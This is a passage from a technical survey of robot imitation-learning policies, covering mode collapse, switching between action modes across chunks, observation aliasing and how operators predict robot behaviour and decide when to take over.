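With matching, the change in the predicted action rose from 0.24 to 1.93 units, about 45% of the reference value. The following table gives the share of runs in the favoured action mode and the task score, which is the percentage of the target covered for Push-T and the success rate for the other tasks. In Stack Blocks and Place Bread, the modes differ in which of two simulated arms goes first. In the last two tasks, a real humanoid robot can use either hand.

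| Task | Favoured mode, ordinary training | Favoured mode, matched noise | Score, ordinary training | Score, matched noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 97.6% | 65.0% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Stack Blocks | 96.7% | 80.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Place Bread | 95.6% | 66.7% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Banana onto plate | 100% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Can into bin | 100% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

Matching fully restored the balance on the humanoid but only partly restored it in simulation. The humanoid results come from one trained policy per method, with 20 runs each, so the drops in success amount to three runs and two runs.

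Two simulated tasks with four action modes each provide better evidence that matching has a drawback. In both tasks, ordinary training lost one mode completely and matching recovered it. When the task was rotating an object with a QR code, the recovered mode succeeded in only 40% of its runs, compared with 85% and 87.5% for the two modes that ordinary policies used most. When the task was placing a shoe, the recovered mode succeeded in about 86%. The timing of the switch to matched noise also matters. On Push-T, switching after 50 passes through the data left 65% of runs in the favoured direction, while switching after 100 left 77%.

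### Why smooth policies have few action modes

Zhang and colleagues studied how training goes wrong. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proved a limit that applies however a policy is trained. They hold the observation fixed and treat the whole sampling process as a map from noise to actions. Let L be the furthest the action can move per unit change in the noise, so a small L means a smooth map. Let Δ be the smallest distance between any two action modes, and N the number of modes that the policy gives a probability above some threshold τ.

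Two noise vectors that lead to different action modes must be at least Δ/L apart, because a smaller change in the noise could not move the action far enough. The noise that leads to each mode therefore occupies its own region, with gaps of at least Δ/L between the regions. Widening every region by just under half that distance still leaves them separate, so their probabilities still add up to no more than 1. A standard theorem about normal distributions gives the least probability that a region can have after it has been widened. The result is

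N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + Δ/(2L)) ≤ 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. When L is small compared with Δ, the value of Φ is close to 1 and there is room for only one action mode.

In the example of the arm and the box, the two paths are 40 centimetres apart. If we ignore the scatter around each path, a policy needs an L of at least 16 centimetres per unit of noise to give each path a probability above 10%. With five paths at the same spacing, it would need an L of about 45.

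These are lenient requirements, because they leave the remaining probability free to fall between the paths, where the box is. Datres and colleagues therefore derived a second limit. If B is the probability of an action that belongs to none of the modes, then

L · B ≥ (N − 1) · (Δ/2) · φ(Φ⁻¹(τ))

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Keeping B down to 1% in the same example requires an L of at least 350 centimetres. Somewhere near the boundary, then, a change of 0.1 in the noise has to be able to move the path by about 35 centimetres. A smoother policy must either give up one of the sides or aim at the box more often.

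Many techniques that stabilise neural network training penalise steep maps, and Datres and colleagues warn that these techniques may encourage mode collapse. The limit doesn't mean that any particular policy will collapse, since a network can learn a steep map. The weak response that Zhang and colleagues measured looks like the same problem, although they measured it within a single denoising step and the limit applies to the whole process.

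Policies with a latent variable, such as ACT, can lose action modes in another way. The penalty that keeps their latents close to a normal distribution also limits how much information the latent carries about which way the demonstrator went. In a simple navigation task with two routes, one such policy succeeded in 90% of runs when the penalty had a weight of 0.1. At 0.62, the latent held no information about the route, and every run failed. The default weight in ACT is 10, which Datres and colleagues expect to produce policies with a single action mode. If they are right, training has already removed most of the variety, so setting the latent to zero on the robot removes little more.

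### Choices in the demonstrations themselves

Datres and colleagues also estimated how many action modes common datasets contain. For a given state, their method finds similar states in other demonstrations, groups the actions that followed, and counts each group that holds at least 2.5% of the probability. On four artificial tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 known modes, it estimated 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92.

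On the robot benchmarks, the average number of modes was close to one. Looking 30 actions ahead, the method found an average of 1.01 modes for Push-T, 1.03 for LIBERO, 1.07 for Meta-World (50 simulated tasks), 1.16 for a two-block pushing task, and 1.23 for Kitchen. Regression policies also did reasonably well on these benchmarks. The LIBERO figure agrees with what Jia and colleagues reported.

A policy can average close to one mode per state and still have more than one in some states. If one state in 20 offers two ways to proceed and the rest offer one, the average is 1.05. Datres and colleagues suggest that the ambiguity may be concentrated at the start of a task or where the task branches. Choices at those few points can determine how the whole run goes for the operator.

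In a physical task designed to offer a choice, a surgical robot had to grasp a piece of bowel in a model abdomen while avoiding a sensitive area, and it could grasp safely on either side of that area. The researchers recorded 45 demonstrations for each side and tested each policy in 20 trials. The estimated number of action modes over 30 actions was 2.27, slightly above the true value of two. The regression policy averaged the two sides and failed every trial. One of the latent-variable policies collapsed to a single side but succeeded in 85% of trials, so engineers who looked only at the success rate would have little reason to notice the collapse.

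### Where policies do vary

Datres and colleagues found plenty of variation in the four artificial tasks, which involved steering a point around obstacles. Each task had 1,000 demonstrations, all in the same layout, and the policy planned the entire 60-step path from one image. Flow and diffusion policies used between 95% and 100% of the available routes. With two or four routes, they succeeded in 89% to 100% of runs. With 16, success fell to between 41% and 49%, even though the policies still used nearly every route. When the researchers tried noise vectors between two that led to different routes, about half produced invalid paths in the 16-route tasks, and almost none did in the easier ones. This is the trade-off their second limit describes.

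These policies kept 16 routes, while the ones trained by Zhang and colleagues could not keep two. Plan length may partly explain the difference. Whole paths around different obstacles are far apart, whereas two short chunks at the start of a push can be very similar, and noise mixes actions that are close together. The artificial tasks also involved no replanning, so feedback could not strengthen a small bias. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

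*Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (Saied, Vernade and colleagues, 2026) provides more realistic evidence from two large generalist policies, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and GR00T N1.5, in versions trained on human demonstrations of 300 simulated household tasks. For each of 300 fixed observations, the researchers sampled 1,024 action chunks, fitted a single normal distribution to half of them and compared it with the other half. For the Xiaomi model's changes in position, the typical error was 0.8% of the size of the commands, compared with 0.7% for normally distributed data. For GR00T, the figures were 4.6% and 3.3%. For most of these observations, then, both policies seem to scatter their actions around one motion. However, the comparison doesn't count action modes and could miss a small second cluster.

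The Xiaomi policy varied more over a whole run. Saied and colleagues ran it 32 times from the same starting images and robot state in each of six scenes. In one scene, where the robot had to load a dishwasher, it moved a cup first in 19 runs and a bowl first in 13. In each of the other five, it began with the same object in 28 to 32 runs. The researchers had picked these scenes while searching for variety, so the dishwasher result may be unusual.

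More than one order led to success in a lunch-packing task, where the robot had to put a garlic and a chicken drumstick into each container. The Xiaomi policy succeeded in only three of 32 attempts, but each success used a different order. The researchers also built a simplified version of the policy that draws the arm's movements from a single normal distribution each time it plans. It also succeeded three times, twice by moving both garlics and then both drumsticks, and once by alternating between them.

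A single distribution at each step can produce different orders because feedback can amplify small differences. Saied and colleagues illustrate this with a point that moves towards a round obstacle in small random steps. If it strays 0.035 units to one side, the average of its next step shifts a further 0.025 units the same way. Small deviations therefore grow until the point is clearly on one side. The 128 simulated paths split between the two sides, although no single step involved a choice between left and right. In the lunch-packing runs, the simplified policy also drew its on-off commands at random, which may have contributed to the different orders.

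### What separates the two groups

The policies that varied little had mostly learned one task from a few hundred demonstrations with widely varied starting positions. In such data, the block's position usually determines what the demonstrator did next. The artificial navigation tasks, by contrast, had 1,000 demonstrations of the same scene. Such dense coverage exposes the network to alternative actions, but the Push-T experiment with mirrored data shows that the network may still not reproduce them.

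How closely the instruction specifies the task also matters. LIBERO instructions are specific, and Datres and colleagues found almost no alternatives among demonstrations that share one. A request to load a dishwasher leaves open whether to start with the cup or the bowl. The training data for a policy that covers hundreds of tasks will include many such requests, and different demonstrators may have made different choices. This would explain why the clearest variation from an identical start appeared in a generalist policy, but none of these studies varied the number of tasks, the coverage or the wording while holding the other two fixed.

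Much therefore remains unknown about large generalist policies. Pan and colleagues left open to what extent separate action modes appear when a policy learns many tasks. Datres and colleagues left open whether large datasets from real robots are as uniform as the simulated benchmarks. Saied and colleagues provide the most direct counts, but only for six selected scenes in simulation. They also used only one released version of each model, so their counts cannot show whether another round of training would make the robot start with a different object.

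Some evidence suggests that the benchmarks offer more choice than the averages imply. Saied and colleagues mention an earlier policy, Q-FAT, that represents its actions as a weighted mixture of normal distributions. In Kitchen and the block-pushing task, Q-FAT had one active mode at about 70% of steps and more than one at the rest. The number of modes researchers find may therefore depend on the type of policy as well as the task.

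### A new favourite side after retraining

A collapsed policy is easy for an operator to work with at first. In the Push-T experiment, an operator who had seen one run and expected the next to go the same way would usually have been right. The behavior of the two policies that sometimes changed direction would have been harder to learn. They changed direction in about one run in eight, so an operator could easily watch ten runs without seeing it happen.

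Retraining can change which side the policy favours. Suppose engineers retrain it on the same balanced demonstrations with a new seed, and each side is equally likely to become the favourite. Half of all updates would then reverse the side the arm usually takes. An operator who had watched 500 passes on the left would see the arm go right on the first run after such an update, and on nearly every run after that. The success rate might not change, so the usual tests before release could miss the reversal.

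If the demonstrators had strongly preferred one side, the policy would probably favour that side after most training runs. Zhang and colleagues used only balanced demonstrations, so their results do not show how strong the preference would have to be.

Engineers could check for a reversal with little effort by running the new version a few times in each situation known to offer a choice, and could then tell operators which way it goes. Even one run would usually show which side a collapsed policy favours. Finding an action mode that the policy uses once in 20 runs would take many more runs, and these tests would not cover choices that nobody had thought of.

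When an arm always takes the same route, the operator may also not realize that its policy can't produce the other one. If someone leaves a crate on the arm's usual side, an operator who knows that the demonstrations included both routes may wait for the arm to switch. A collapsed policy may be unable to, and the operator will then have to take over.

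## Switching between action modes during a task

A policy that has kept two action modes can start around the box on the left and then head right half a second later, while a policy with only one mode left will keep going the same way. The policy with two modes usually draws fresh initial noise each time it replans, and the standard training objective does nothing to link one chunk of actions to the next, as *WarmPrior* (2026) points out. One chunk may be a sound plan for passing on the left and the next for passing on the right, but a robot that executes the start of one and then the start of the other can run straight into the box.

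Mode switching is a change of action mode between successive chunks of the same run. *IMLE Policy* (2025) treats it as a risk for any policy that accurately captures several action modes. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, illustrate it with an obstacle that a robot can pass above or below. The current chunk takes the robot above the obstacle. After three actions, the robot starts computing the next chunk, which goes below but is not ready until seven actions later. By then the robot is well on its way up, and following the new chunk would require a sudden, violent acceleration.

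People seldom switch between modes like this. Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bidirectional Decoding* that a demonstrator's actions depend on things the camera does not show, such as which hand they prefer or which subgoal they are working on. These influences vary between demonstrations but can last for many steps within one. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) similarly describe demonstrators in *IntentVLA* as "locally committed", meaning that their choices differ between episodes but they usually stick to a choice once they have made it.

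Training can lose this commitment because it cuts each demonstration into separate pairs of an observation and the chunk of actions that followed. The network can learn from these pairs that half the people in a given position went left, but not that someone who was going left half a second ago kept going left, unless the observation contains some sign of the earlier movement.

### The probability of a switch

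Lian and colleagues give a formula for the probability that two successive chunks use different action modes:

P = 1 − Σ p_t(z) · p_{t+r}(z)

where the sum runs over the action modes z, p_t(z) is the probability that the policy picks mode z when it plans at time t, and r is the number of actions before it plans again. Each term is the probability that both chunks use the same particular mode, so the sum is the probability that they agree. The formula assumes that the two draws are independent.

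With two equally likely action modes, P is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, so the policy switches at half of all replanning steps. If it goes left 90% of the time and right otherwise, P is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. A switch is more likely when there are more options, and P is 0.75 if the policy is equally likely to pick up any of four objects first.

The chance of at least one switch grows quickly over a run. A robot that replans every half-second makes six draws in three seconds. If the draws are independent, the chance that all six agree is about 3% for the even split (0.5⁶ + 0.5⁶) and about 53% for the uneven one (0.9⁶ + 0.1⁶). Even with a strong preference for the left, the robot would switch at least once in those three seconds in nearly half of its runs.

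### How movement breaks the tie

Those figures apply only if the probabilities stay the same at every replanning step. They normally change, because each chunk moves the arm, and an arm that has drifted left is more likely to continue left.

Suppose the two sides start out equally likely, and every centimetre the arm moves to one side multiplies the odds of continuing to that side by 1.5. If the first chunk moves the arm eight centimetres left, the odds of continuing left are about 26 to one, so the next chunk goes left 96% of the time. After two such chunks, the next goes left 99.8% of the time. The chance that all six draws agree is about 96%, compared with 3% when the probabilities were fixed.

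Diffusion Policy kept to one side within each Push-T run, perhaps partly because it predicts actions in sequences. Chi and colleagues argue that this helps keep the actions consistent. Carrying out several actions before sampling again also gives the robot time to move off centre.

If the robot replans after every action, there is less time for this. In the same example, an arm that has moved only one centimetre to the left has odds of 1.5 to one in favour of staying left, so the next draw sends it back 40% of the time. If moving to one side did not make that side more likely, fast replanning could bring back the averaging problem that sampling was meant to solve. After 20 actions that each move the arm one centimetre sideways, an arm that keeps to one side is clear of the box, while one that draws a new side for every action is typically only four or five centimetres from the centre and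 still heading for the box.

An uneven preference changes which runs contain a reversal. If the odds start at nine to one in favour of the left, with the same factor of 1.5 per centimetre, an arm that starts left turns back at the next replanning step in about 0.4% of cases, but an arm that starts right does so in 26%. In this example, most reversals would occur on runs that started to the right, which would already look unusual to the operator. When the arm then returned to the left, it could look as if it had corrected a mistake, although both directions were safe.

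A longer execution horizon reduces switching because the policy draws actions less often and the robot moves further between draws. But Liu and colleagues show that no single horizon is best in all conditions. Longer horizons help when the demonstrator's earlier choices matter and the scene is predictable, while shorter ones help when the scene can change without warning. In their example, a robot tries to catch a moving trolley. It reacts too late with a long horizon, and with a short one it moves jerkily if the demonstrators included both left-handers and right-handers.

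### When the image hides the earlier choice

A robot's movement can settle the choice between two actions only if the next observation shows which way the robot was going. Suppose a robot has to take a slice of bread from a plate, put it in a skillet and later return it to the plate. While the gripper holds the bread in mid-air, the image may look the same on the way to the skillet as on the way back. This is observation aliasing, in which situations that call for different actions produce nearly identical observations.

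Lian and colleagues built a set of 12 simulated tasks, called AliasBench, to test how well policies handle it. Four tasks, including the one with the bread, involve moving an object out and back. In three others, the right destination depends on where the object started, as when a phone has to go from a stand to a pad or from the pad to the stand. Two tasks involve passing an object from one arm to the other, with a midpoint that looks almost the same in both directions. In the last three, a brief cue identifies the target, such as a light that flashes under one of several blocks.

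To check that the images were ambiguous, the researchers used a vision-language model to turn each one into a list of numbers, then found the five most similar images from other moments. On average, 49.7% of these neighbours came from a situation with a different "intent", their term for what the robot should do next. With a second model, the figure was 51.3%. For a task with two equally common intents, choosing neighbours at random would give 50%, so knowing which images were similar was almost no help in predicting the right action. The images could still contain small clues that these general-purpose models discard but a trained policy could use.

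The researchers then trained policies on 100 demonstrations per task. Their model, IntentVLA, compresses the last 16 images from the robot's head camera, which cover about half a second, and combines the result with the current image and the instruction. The other policies in the table use the same kind of underlying model, with or without extra images. The figures are success rates in percent.

| What the policy sees | Out and back | Origin matters | Two arms | Brief cue | Average |
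|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 6.0 | 15.7 | 5.5 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| Also the last 4 images | 7.3 | 19.3 | 2.5 | 11.0 | 10.4 |
| Also 4 images spread over the last 16 | 31.8 | 47.3 | 6.0 | 18.7 | 28.1 |
| IntentVLA | 49.3 | 74.7 | 17.0 | 31.3 | 45.8 |

Four consecutive images, which cover only about an eighth of a second, barely helped. Spreading four images over half a second nearly tripled the average. Half a second is often too short to include the moment when the robot picked the object up, but it can show which way the arm has been moving, which may be enough for the policy to infer what it was doing. A longer window of 24 images improved IntentVLA's results on the tasks with a brief cue but lowered its overall average to 43.7%.

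The rise from 9.0% to 45.8% measures how much recent history helps, but not how much of the improvement came from less switching. Each AliasBench situation has only one correct continuation, so a policy could follow a single plan without switching and still fail because the plan was wrong. By contrast, an arm can pass a box on either side as long as it doesn't switch sides partway.

A test on a real two-armed robot came closer to a free choice, because the robot could put four snacks into a bag in any order. Lian and colleagues note that a policy without history can start towards one snack and turn to another after replanning. Over 50 trials, the policy that saw only the current image bagged an average of 1.20 snacks and never bagged all four. IntentVLA averaged 1.86 and bagged all four in three trials. The researchers did not report how often either policy changed target, so some of the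 gain may have come from better grasping.

Past images are less useful when there is no ambiguity for them to resolve. In a simulated task of putting a spoon on a towel, success fell from 83.0% to 70.8% with IntentVLA. The researchers suggest that the older images may have drawn attention away from the small, thin spoon.

### What an observer sees

When a robot switches between action modes during a task, an operator may see it hesitate, swing back and forth, or turn back halfway through a movement. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot stacking bowls. Several bowls looked alike, and either arm could pick one up. Over successive chunks, the robot alternated between bowls and between arms, with "visibly hesitant corrections".

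This happened even though the robot already used a method that ties each new chunk to the previous one. With a more effective method, the average task time fell from 52.9 seconds to 42.7. The researchers attribute the reduction to less switching, but they illustrate the switching with one representative run and do not count how often it happened. Smoother motion in general could explain part of the difference.

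Switching can also make a task fail. *SEAM* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated run in which the π0.5 model changed its goal while carrying an object and dropped it.

A policy can hesitate without switching between routes. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, looked at demonstrations of opening a drawer. When the gripper reached the handle, the demonstrators paused for several steps before pulling, perhaps to make sure of their grip. A policy that learned from them may pause in the same place because it is copying them correctly.

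However, fresh draws can make the length of such a pause unpredictable. Suppose every demonstrator waits for exactly ten steps and the image doesn't change in the meantime. A policy that plans one action at a time is trained on ten examples of waiting for every one of pulling, so at each step it has a 1 in 11 chance of pulling. It will wait ten steps on average, but it will pull immediately on 9% of runs and wait at least 20 steps on 15%. During the long waits, an operator could think the robot is stuck. A policy that plans actions in chunks can learn the full pause if each chunk is longer than the pause.

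### Measuring disagreement between chunks

Successive chunks usually overlap, so researchers can measure how well they agree. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, π0.5 predicted 50 actions at a time, and the robot carried out ten before replanning. The remaining 40 covered the same future moments as the first 40 of the next chunk, so the two sets would have been identical if the plan had not changed.

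Zhan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disagreement between the old and new action chunks. In an intention conflict, the new chunk reverses the motion, while in a position gap it continues in the same direction but starts from a slightly different place. Their method, SEAM, calculates the squared difference between the two predictions over the first 20 overlapping actions. It uses the result to nudge the new chunk towards the old plan while the policy is still generating it.

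To report how smoothly the robot moved, they used the actions it actually carried out. Their measure of jerk is

j_t = ‖a_{t+1} − 2a_t + a_{t−1}‖

which is zero when the action changes at a steady rate and large when it changes abruptly. Without SEAM, jerk averaged 0.195 where one chunk gave way to the next and 0.094 elsewhere, so the motion was about twice as uneven at the joins. With SEAM, jerk at the joins fell to 0.141.

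Small position gaps, rather than mode switching, probably explain much of this unevenness, because the tests used ten tasks from LIBERO, where distinct alternatives are rare. The variance of the jerk at the joins was 0.165, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.41, or twice the average. This suggests that most joins were fairly smooth and a few had large jumps. Some of those jumps could be reversals, but the measure doesn't distinguish reversals from other abrupt commands. The policy still succeeded in 94.8% of runs.

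Lian and colleagues measured how much successive chunks disagreed in the ambiguous parts of each AliasBench task, using the average squared difference between their predictions for the same moments. IntentVLA reduced this from 0.219 to 0.181 compared with the policy that saw four images spread over the last 16, and it was lower in all 12 tasks. The 90th percentile also fell, from 0.298 to 0.233. Because the comparison policy already had some history, these figures do not show how much conflict there was without any. They also do not give a switching rate, since many small differences can produce the same average as a few reversals.

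The strongest evidence that switching is often harmless comes from Lazzati and colleagues, who tested a policy on 90 LIBERO tasks. The policy succeeded in 68.9% of runs when it replanned after every action, compared with 89.2% when it carried out longer parts of each chunk. Frequent switching does not seem to explain this gap, because success rose to 94.0% in a version that also made a new draw at every step. This version drew from an image several steps old and used only the action predicted for the present moment. Choosing the age of the image at random for each action gave 93.6%. On three tasks with a real arm, this random version did at least as well as ordinary chunks.

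Mixing successive draws action by action should have been disastrous if the draws had often conflicted. It was not, and the researchers' finding that their policies mostly had a single action mode for a given observation would explain why. Their result therefore applies to tasks without much choice, and shows that poor performance with fast replanning is not in itself a sign of mode switching. The result also depends on the command rate, which was 15 to 20 a second for these robots. At 50 to 60 commands a second, using old images no longer matched the success of chunks, and executing actions in groups of five helped considerably. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that people update their movements only two to ten times a second, so actions recorded at a high rate are closely linked to their neighbours.

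### Resampling or a sensible reaction?

A reversal can also be correct. Suppose the arm is passing the box on the left when someone puts a cup in its way. The next chunk goes right, and the arm turns round. The arm could have made the same movement with no cup there, just because the policy drew different noise. The operator can't see why the policy chose the new chunk. Looking for a cause in the scene helps only up to a point, because the robot's camera may show something hidden from the operator or miss something the operator can see.

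Engineers can separate the effect of new noise from that of a new image by holding the observation fixed and changing only the noise. Wang (2026), in *Noise-Space Attribution and Control of Chunk-Boundary Artifact*, did this with π0.5 in simulation, using the same 16 noise vectors in each of 192 situations. The situation alone accounted for 59% of the variation in how abrupt the join between chunks was. The other 41% depended on the noise, almost entirely in combination with the situation, so a noise vector that produced a smooth join in one situation could produce a jolt in another. Wang measured abruptness but did not identify action modes.

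An engineer can identify the cause of a particular reversal more clearly by sampling many chunks from the policy, for example 100 using the observation stored just before the reversal and 100 using the one stored just after. If about half the chunks go left in both sets, the reversal came from random sampling. If 95 go left before and only five after, something in the observation changed the proportions. The arm's own movement also changes them, but normally in favour of the side it is already on.

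STAC, a monitor from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), makes a similar comparison while the robot is running. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that two individual chunks can differ because of sampling alone, so STAC draws a batch of chunks at each replanning step and compares the distributions where they overlap. It adds up the differences over the run, and the total grows faster when the policy is failing. But a policy that stays at 50/50 produces similar batches each time, so it would get a low score even while the arm swings from side to side. A sensible reaction to the cup would raise the score because it changes the distribution.

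An abrupt change can sometimes help a run succeed. Wang did find that in two LIBERO tasks, failed runs had more abrupt joins than successful ones, even in the first 50 steps and before any contact with objects. But changing the noise at a single replanning step could improve results by making the join either smoother or more abrupt. In one situation, a smoother join raised the number of successes from 127 to 147 out of 180. In another, a more abrupt join raised it from two to 43 out of 60. The second case was the strongest found in a search that began with 223 candidates, and several others showed little or no effect, so such improvements may be rare. Still, an operator who stopped the robot at every abrupt change would also stop some runs that would have succeeded because of the change.

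An operator can infer less from a reversal when the policy often switches for no reason. Suppose the policy reverses in response to something in the scene at one replanning step in 50. If resampling also causes reversals at 18% of the other steps, only about one reversal in ten is a response to the scene. If resampling causes them at 1% of the other steps, about two in three are.

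## What operators can predict, and what happens when they are wrong

The probabilities of the action modes limit how well anyone can predict what a sampled policy will do, however well they understand it. Most operators will do worse than this limit, because they have to learn the probabilities by watching the robot.

### The best possible guess

Suppose a policy uses action mode i with probability p_i, and the operator names one mode before each run. A guess of mode i is right with probability p_i, so the best strategy is to name the most likely mode every time:

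P(correct) = max p_i

An operator will be right most often by always guessing the most likely action. If the arm goes left on 90% of runs, always guessing "left" is correct 90% of the time. Guessing "left" on a random 90% of runs and "right" on the rest is correct only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) uses the same idea to plan predictable behaviour. It assumes an observer who predicts the most probable next action, and it penalises the robot by the probability that this prediction is wrong.

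Some wrong guesses are more surprising than others. Information theory measures the surprise of an event with probability p as −log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin landing heads carries one bit of surprise, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. For an operator who knows the true probabilities, the average surprise per run is the entropy:

H = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i

An operator who assumes different probabilities q_i has an average surprise of −Σ p_i · log₂ q_i, which is never lower than the entropy H. Training can therefore reduce an operator's average surprise to H but no further.

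| Split between two action modes | Best guess is right | Average surprise | Surprise when the rarer mode appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90/10 | 90% | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 98/2 | 98% | 0.14 bits | 5.6 bits |

The 98/2 policy is much easier to predict than the 50/50 policy, but its rare action mode is about as surprising as a coin landing heads five or six times in a row. An operator who supervises 100 runs in a shift will see the rare mode twice on average. With the 50/50 policy, the operator is wrong far more often but has good reason to be ready for either side.

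These figures are for predictions made before the arm moves. An operator who waits for the first movement can predict the route much better, but only if the routes look different early on and the policy rarely switches between them. In the earlier example where each centimetre of sideways movement changed the odds, an arm that had moved eight centimetres left would continue left with odds of 26 to one. The average surprise about its next choice would then be 0.23 bits, down from one bit at the start.

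### Fifty runs on the left

An operator who starts work with a new policy does not know how often it takes each route. If the policy goes right 2% of the time, the chance of seeing no right-hand pass in 50 runs is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. The operator would need 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With a 50/50 policy, the chance that ten runs all go the same way is about 0.2%, so the operator will almost certainly see both routes on the first day.

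An operator who has seen 50 passes, all on the left, can estimate the chance of a right-hand pass with Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes at the start that every possible rate is equally likely. The estimate for the next run is 1 in 52, very close to the true 2%, so a careful operator could be well prepared for a right-hand pass without ever having seen one.

The danger is that people treat a 1 in 52 chance as zero. If the operator believes the chance is 1 in 10,000, the first swing to the right carries 13.3 bits of surprise instead of 5.6. The average surprise also rises from 0.14 to 0.27 bits, but the operator would not notice anything wrong until the arm went right. An operator can therefore become falsely certain about a mostly consistent policy, and each further run to the left makes the belief seem better supported.

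*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem with software agents built on language models. A user who requests the same chart several times may get different visual styles, and the agent may fetch the data one time and make it up from memory another. Bansal and colleagues argue that such variation can prevent users from forming an accurate mental model of how the agent will behave, and that it will probably reduce trust over time. Setting the temperature to zero may not solve the problem, because the agent's surroundings can change in response to its actions. Bansal and colleagues support their argument with examples but did not measure how well users predicted an agent's behavior. They also note that variation is useful when a user wants several options.

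### How beliefs lead to takeovers

A wrong prediction matters most when it leads the operator to take over, or to hold back, at the wrong moment. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model this decision so that a robot can learn both from the moments when people take over and from those when they don't. In their model, the operator has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so the decision depends on what the operator believes the robot will do. For an operator who would take action a, the probability of a takeover is

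P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

where s is the current situation, a′ is the robot's next action as the operator imagines it, and Q is the value of an action, which is high if it leads to a good outcome. E averages over the actions the operator thinks possible, c is the effort of taking over, and Φ is the normal distribution function from the mode-collapse formula. People are therefore likely to take over when they think they can do much better than the robot. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. Someone who expects a collision is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic.

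In the example of the arm and the box, suppose a safe pass on either side is worth 3, a collision is worth −3, and the effort of taking over subtracts 1. If the operator is sure that the arm will pass safely, the probability of a takeover is Φ(3 − 3 − 1), or 16%. If the operator thinks there is a 10% risk of a collision, the expected value of the robot's action falls to 2.4 and the probability of a takeover rises to 34%. At a 50% risk, it is 98%, although the arm could be making the same movement in all three cases.

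In this model, randomness alone gives the operator no reason to take over. An operator who knows that both routes are safe expects a value of 3 whether the policy splits its runs 50/50 or 98/2. Believing that an unfamiliar route will end badly makes a takeover more likely, so teaching operators which routes are safe would help.

To test the model, Korkmaz and Bıyık had ten people supervise a real robot arm whose task was to put an octagonal block through a matching hole. Each participant watched three attempts by a mediocre policy and could take over at any time during later attempts. They intervened at a rate of around 30 to 40%. The model predicted their interventions better than both a rule that always predicted no takeover and a neural network trained on earlier interventions without the model's assumptions.

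These results support the model as a way to predict takeovers. They do not isolate the effect of belief, because the researchers did not give some participants a more accurate picture of the policy than others. Three attempts would also often fail to show participants a rare action mode. If the policy went left nine times in ten, all three attempts would go left 73% of the time.

Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model assumes people have an accurate mental model of the robot. The model also uses only the current situation, so it cannot represent an operator who waits to see whether the robot recovers. Both limitations matter with a sampled policy, because the operator may never have seen one of its routes and may need to watch a strange motion for a while to judge it.

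### When a sound motion looks like a fault

Operators who decide for themselves when to intervene have to monitor the robot continuously and predict accurately what it will do next. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to have surgical robots request help instead. An extra action mode can make the operator's task harder even if the operator knows the probability of each mode.

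Suppose 20 of every 1,000 runs contain a fault that makes the arm swing right and hit something. In the other 980 runs, the policy swings the arm right one time in ten, or 98 times. Faults then cause 20 of the 118 right swings, or 17%. An operator who believes the arm swings right in only one of every 1,000 fault-free runs would estimate that faults cause 95% of right swings.

If a takeover always prevents the damage, it is worthwhile when the chance of a fault exceeds

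c / (c + L)

where c is now the cost of an unnecessary takeover and L the cost of missing a fault. If missing a fault is nine times as costly, the threshold is 10%. Even the well-informed operator should then take over on every swing to the right, which prevents 20 accidents and interrupts 98 sound runs. If missing a fault is only three times as costly, the threshold is 25%, so the same operator should let the arm continue and accept the 20 accidents. The operator who puts the chance of a fault at 95% would take over in both cases.

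If every sound run went left, a swing to the right would always mean a fault, and the operator could prevent all 20 accidents without interrupting any sound runs. In this example, the second route is as safe as the first but makes the policy harder to supervise.

An operator can tell a fault from a sound pass by watching later parts of the motion, but has little time to do so when the arm's usual path runs only ten centimetres from the side of the box.

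Ordinary variation can also make an operator wait too long. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot's hesitation may be a sign of caution, yielding, replanning or failure. In the drawer example, a policy that planned one action at a time paused for ten steps on average before pulling the handle, but the length of the pause varied at random. An operator who wanted to interrupt no more than 5% of normal pauses would have to wait 32 steps before treating the robot as stuck. If every normal pause lasted exactly ten steps, the operator could act at the eleventh. On a robot that takes ten commands a second, the random variation delays the response to a real fault by about two seconds.

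The harm from an unnecessary takeover depends partly on what else the operator has to do. Thompson and colleagues note that a false alarm can distract a surgeon from another patient or robot and so cause a failure there. They therefore set the alarm threshold to minimise missed failures plus false alarms, weighting each false alarm by the chance that it causes a failure elsewhere. Raising the alarm more readily does not always catch more failures. In 20 trials on chicken tissue, an alarm based on uncertainty about the robot's position caught 10 of the 11 runs that needed help and interrupted 3 of the 9 that didn't. Adding a second signal, based on rotation, doubled the false alarms to 6 and caught no further failures.

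The surgical robot measured its own uncertainty, whereas an operator has to judge a robot's uncertainty from its motion. The same two errors are possible in both cases, and an operator who supervises several robots has the same problem of divided attention.

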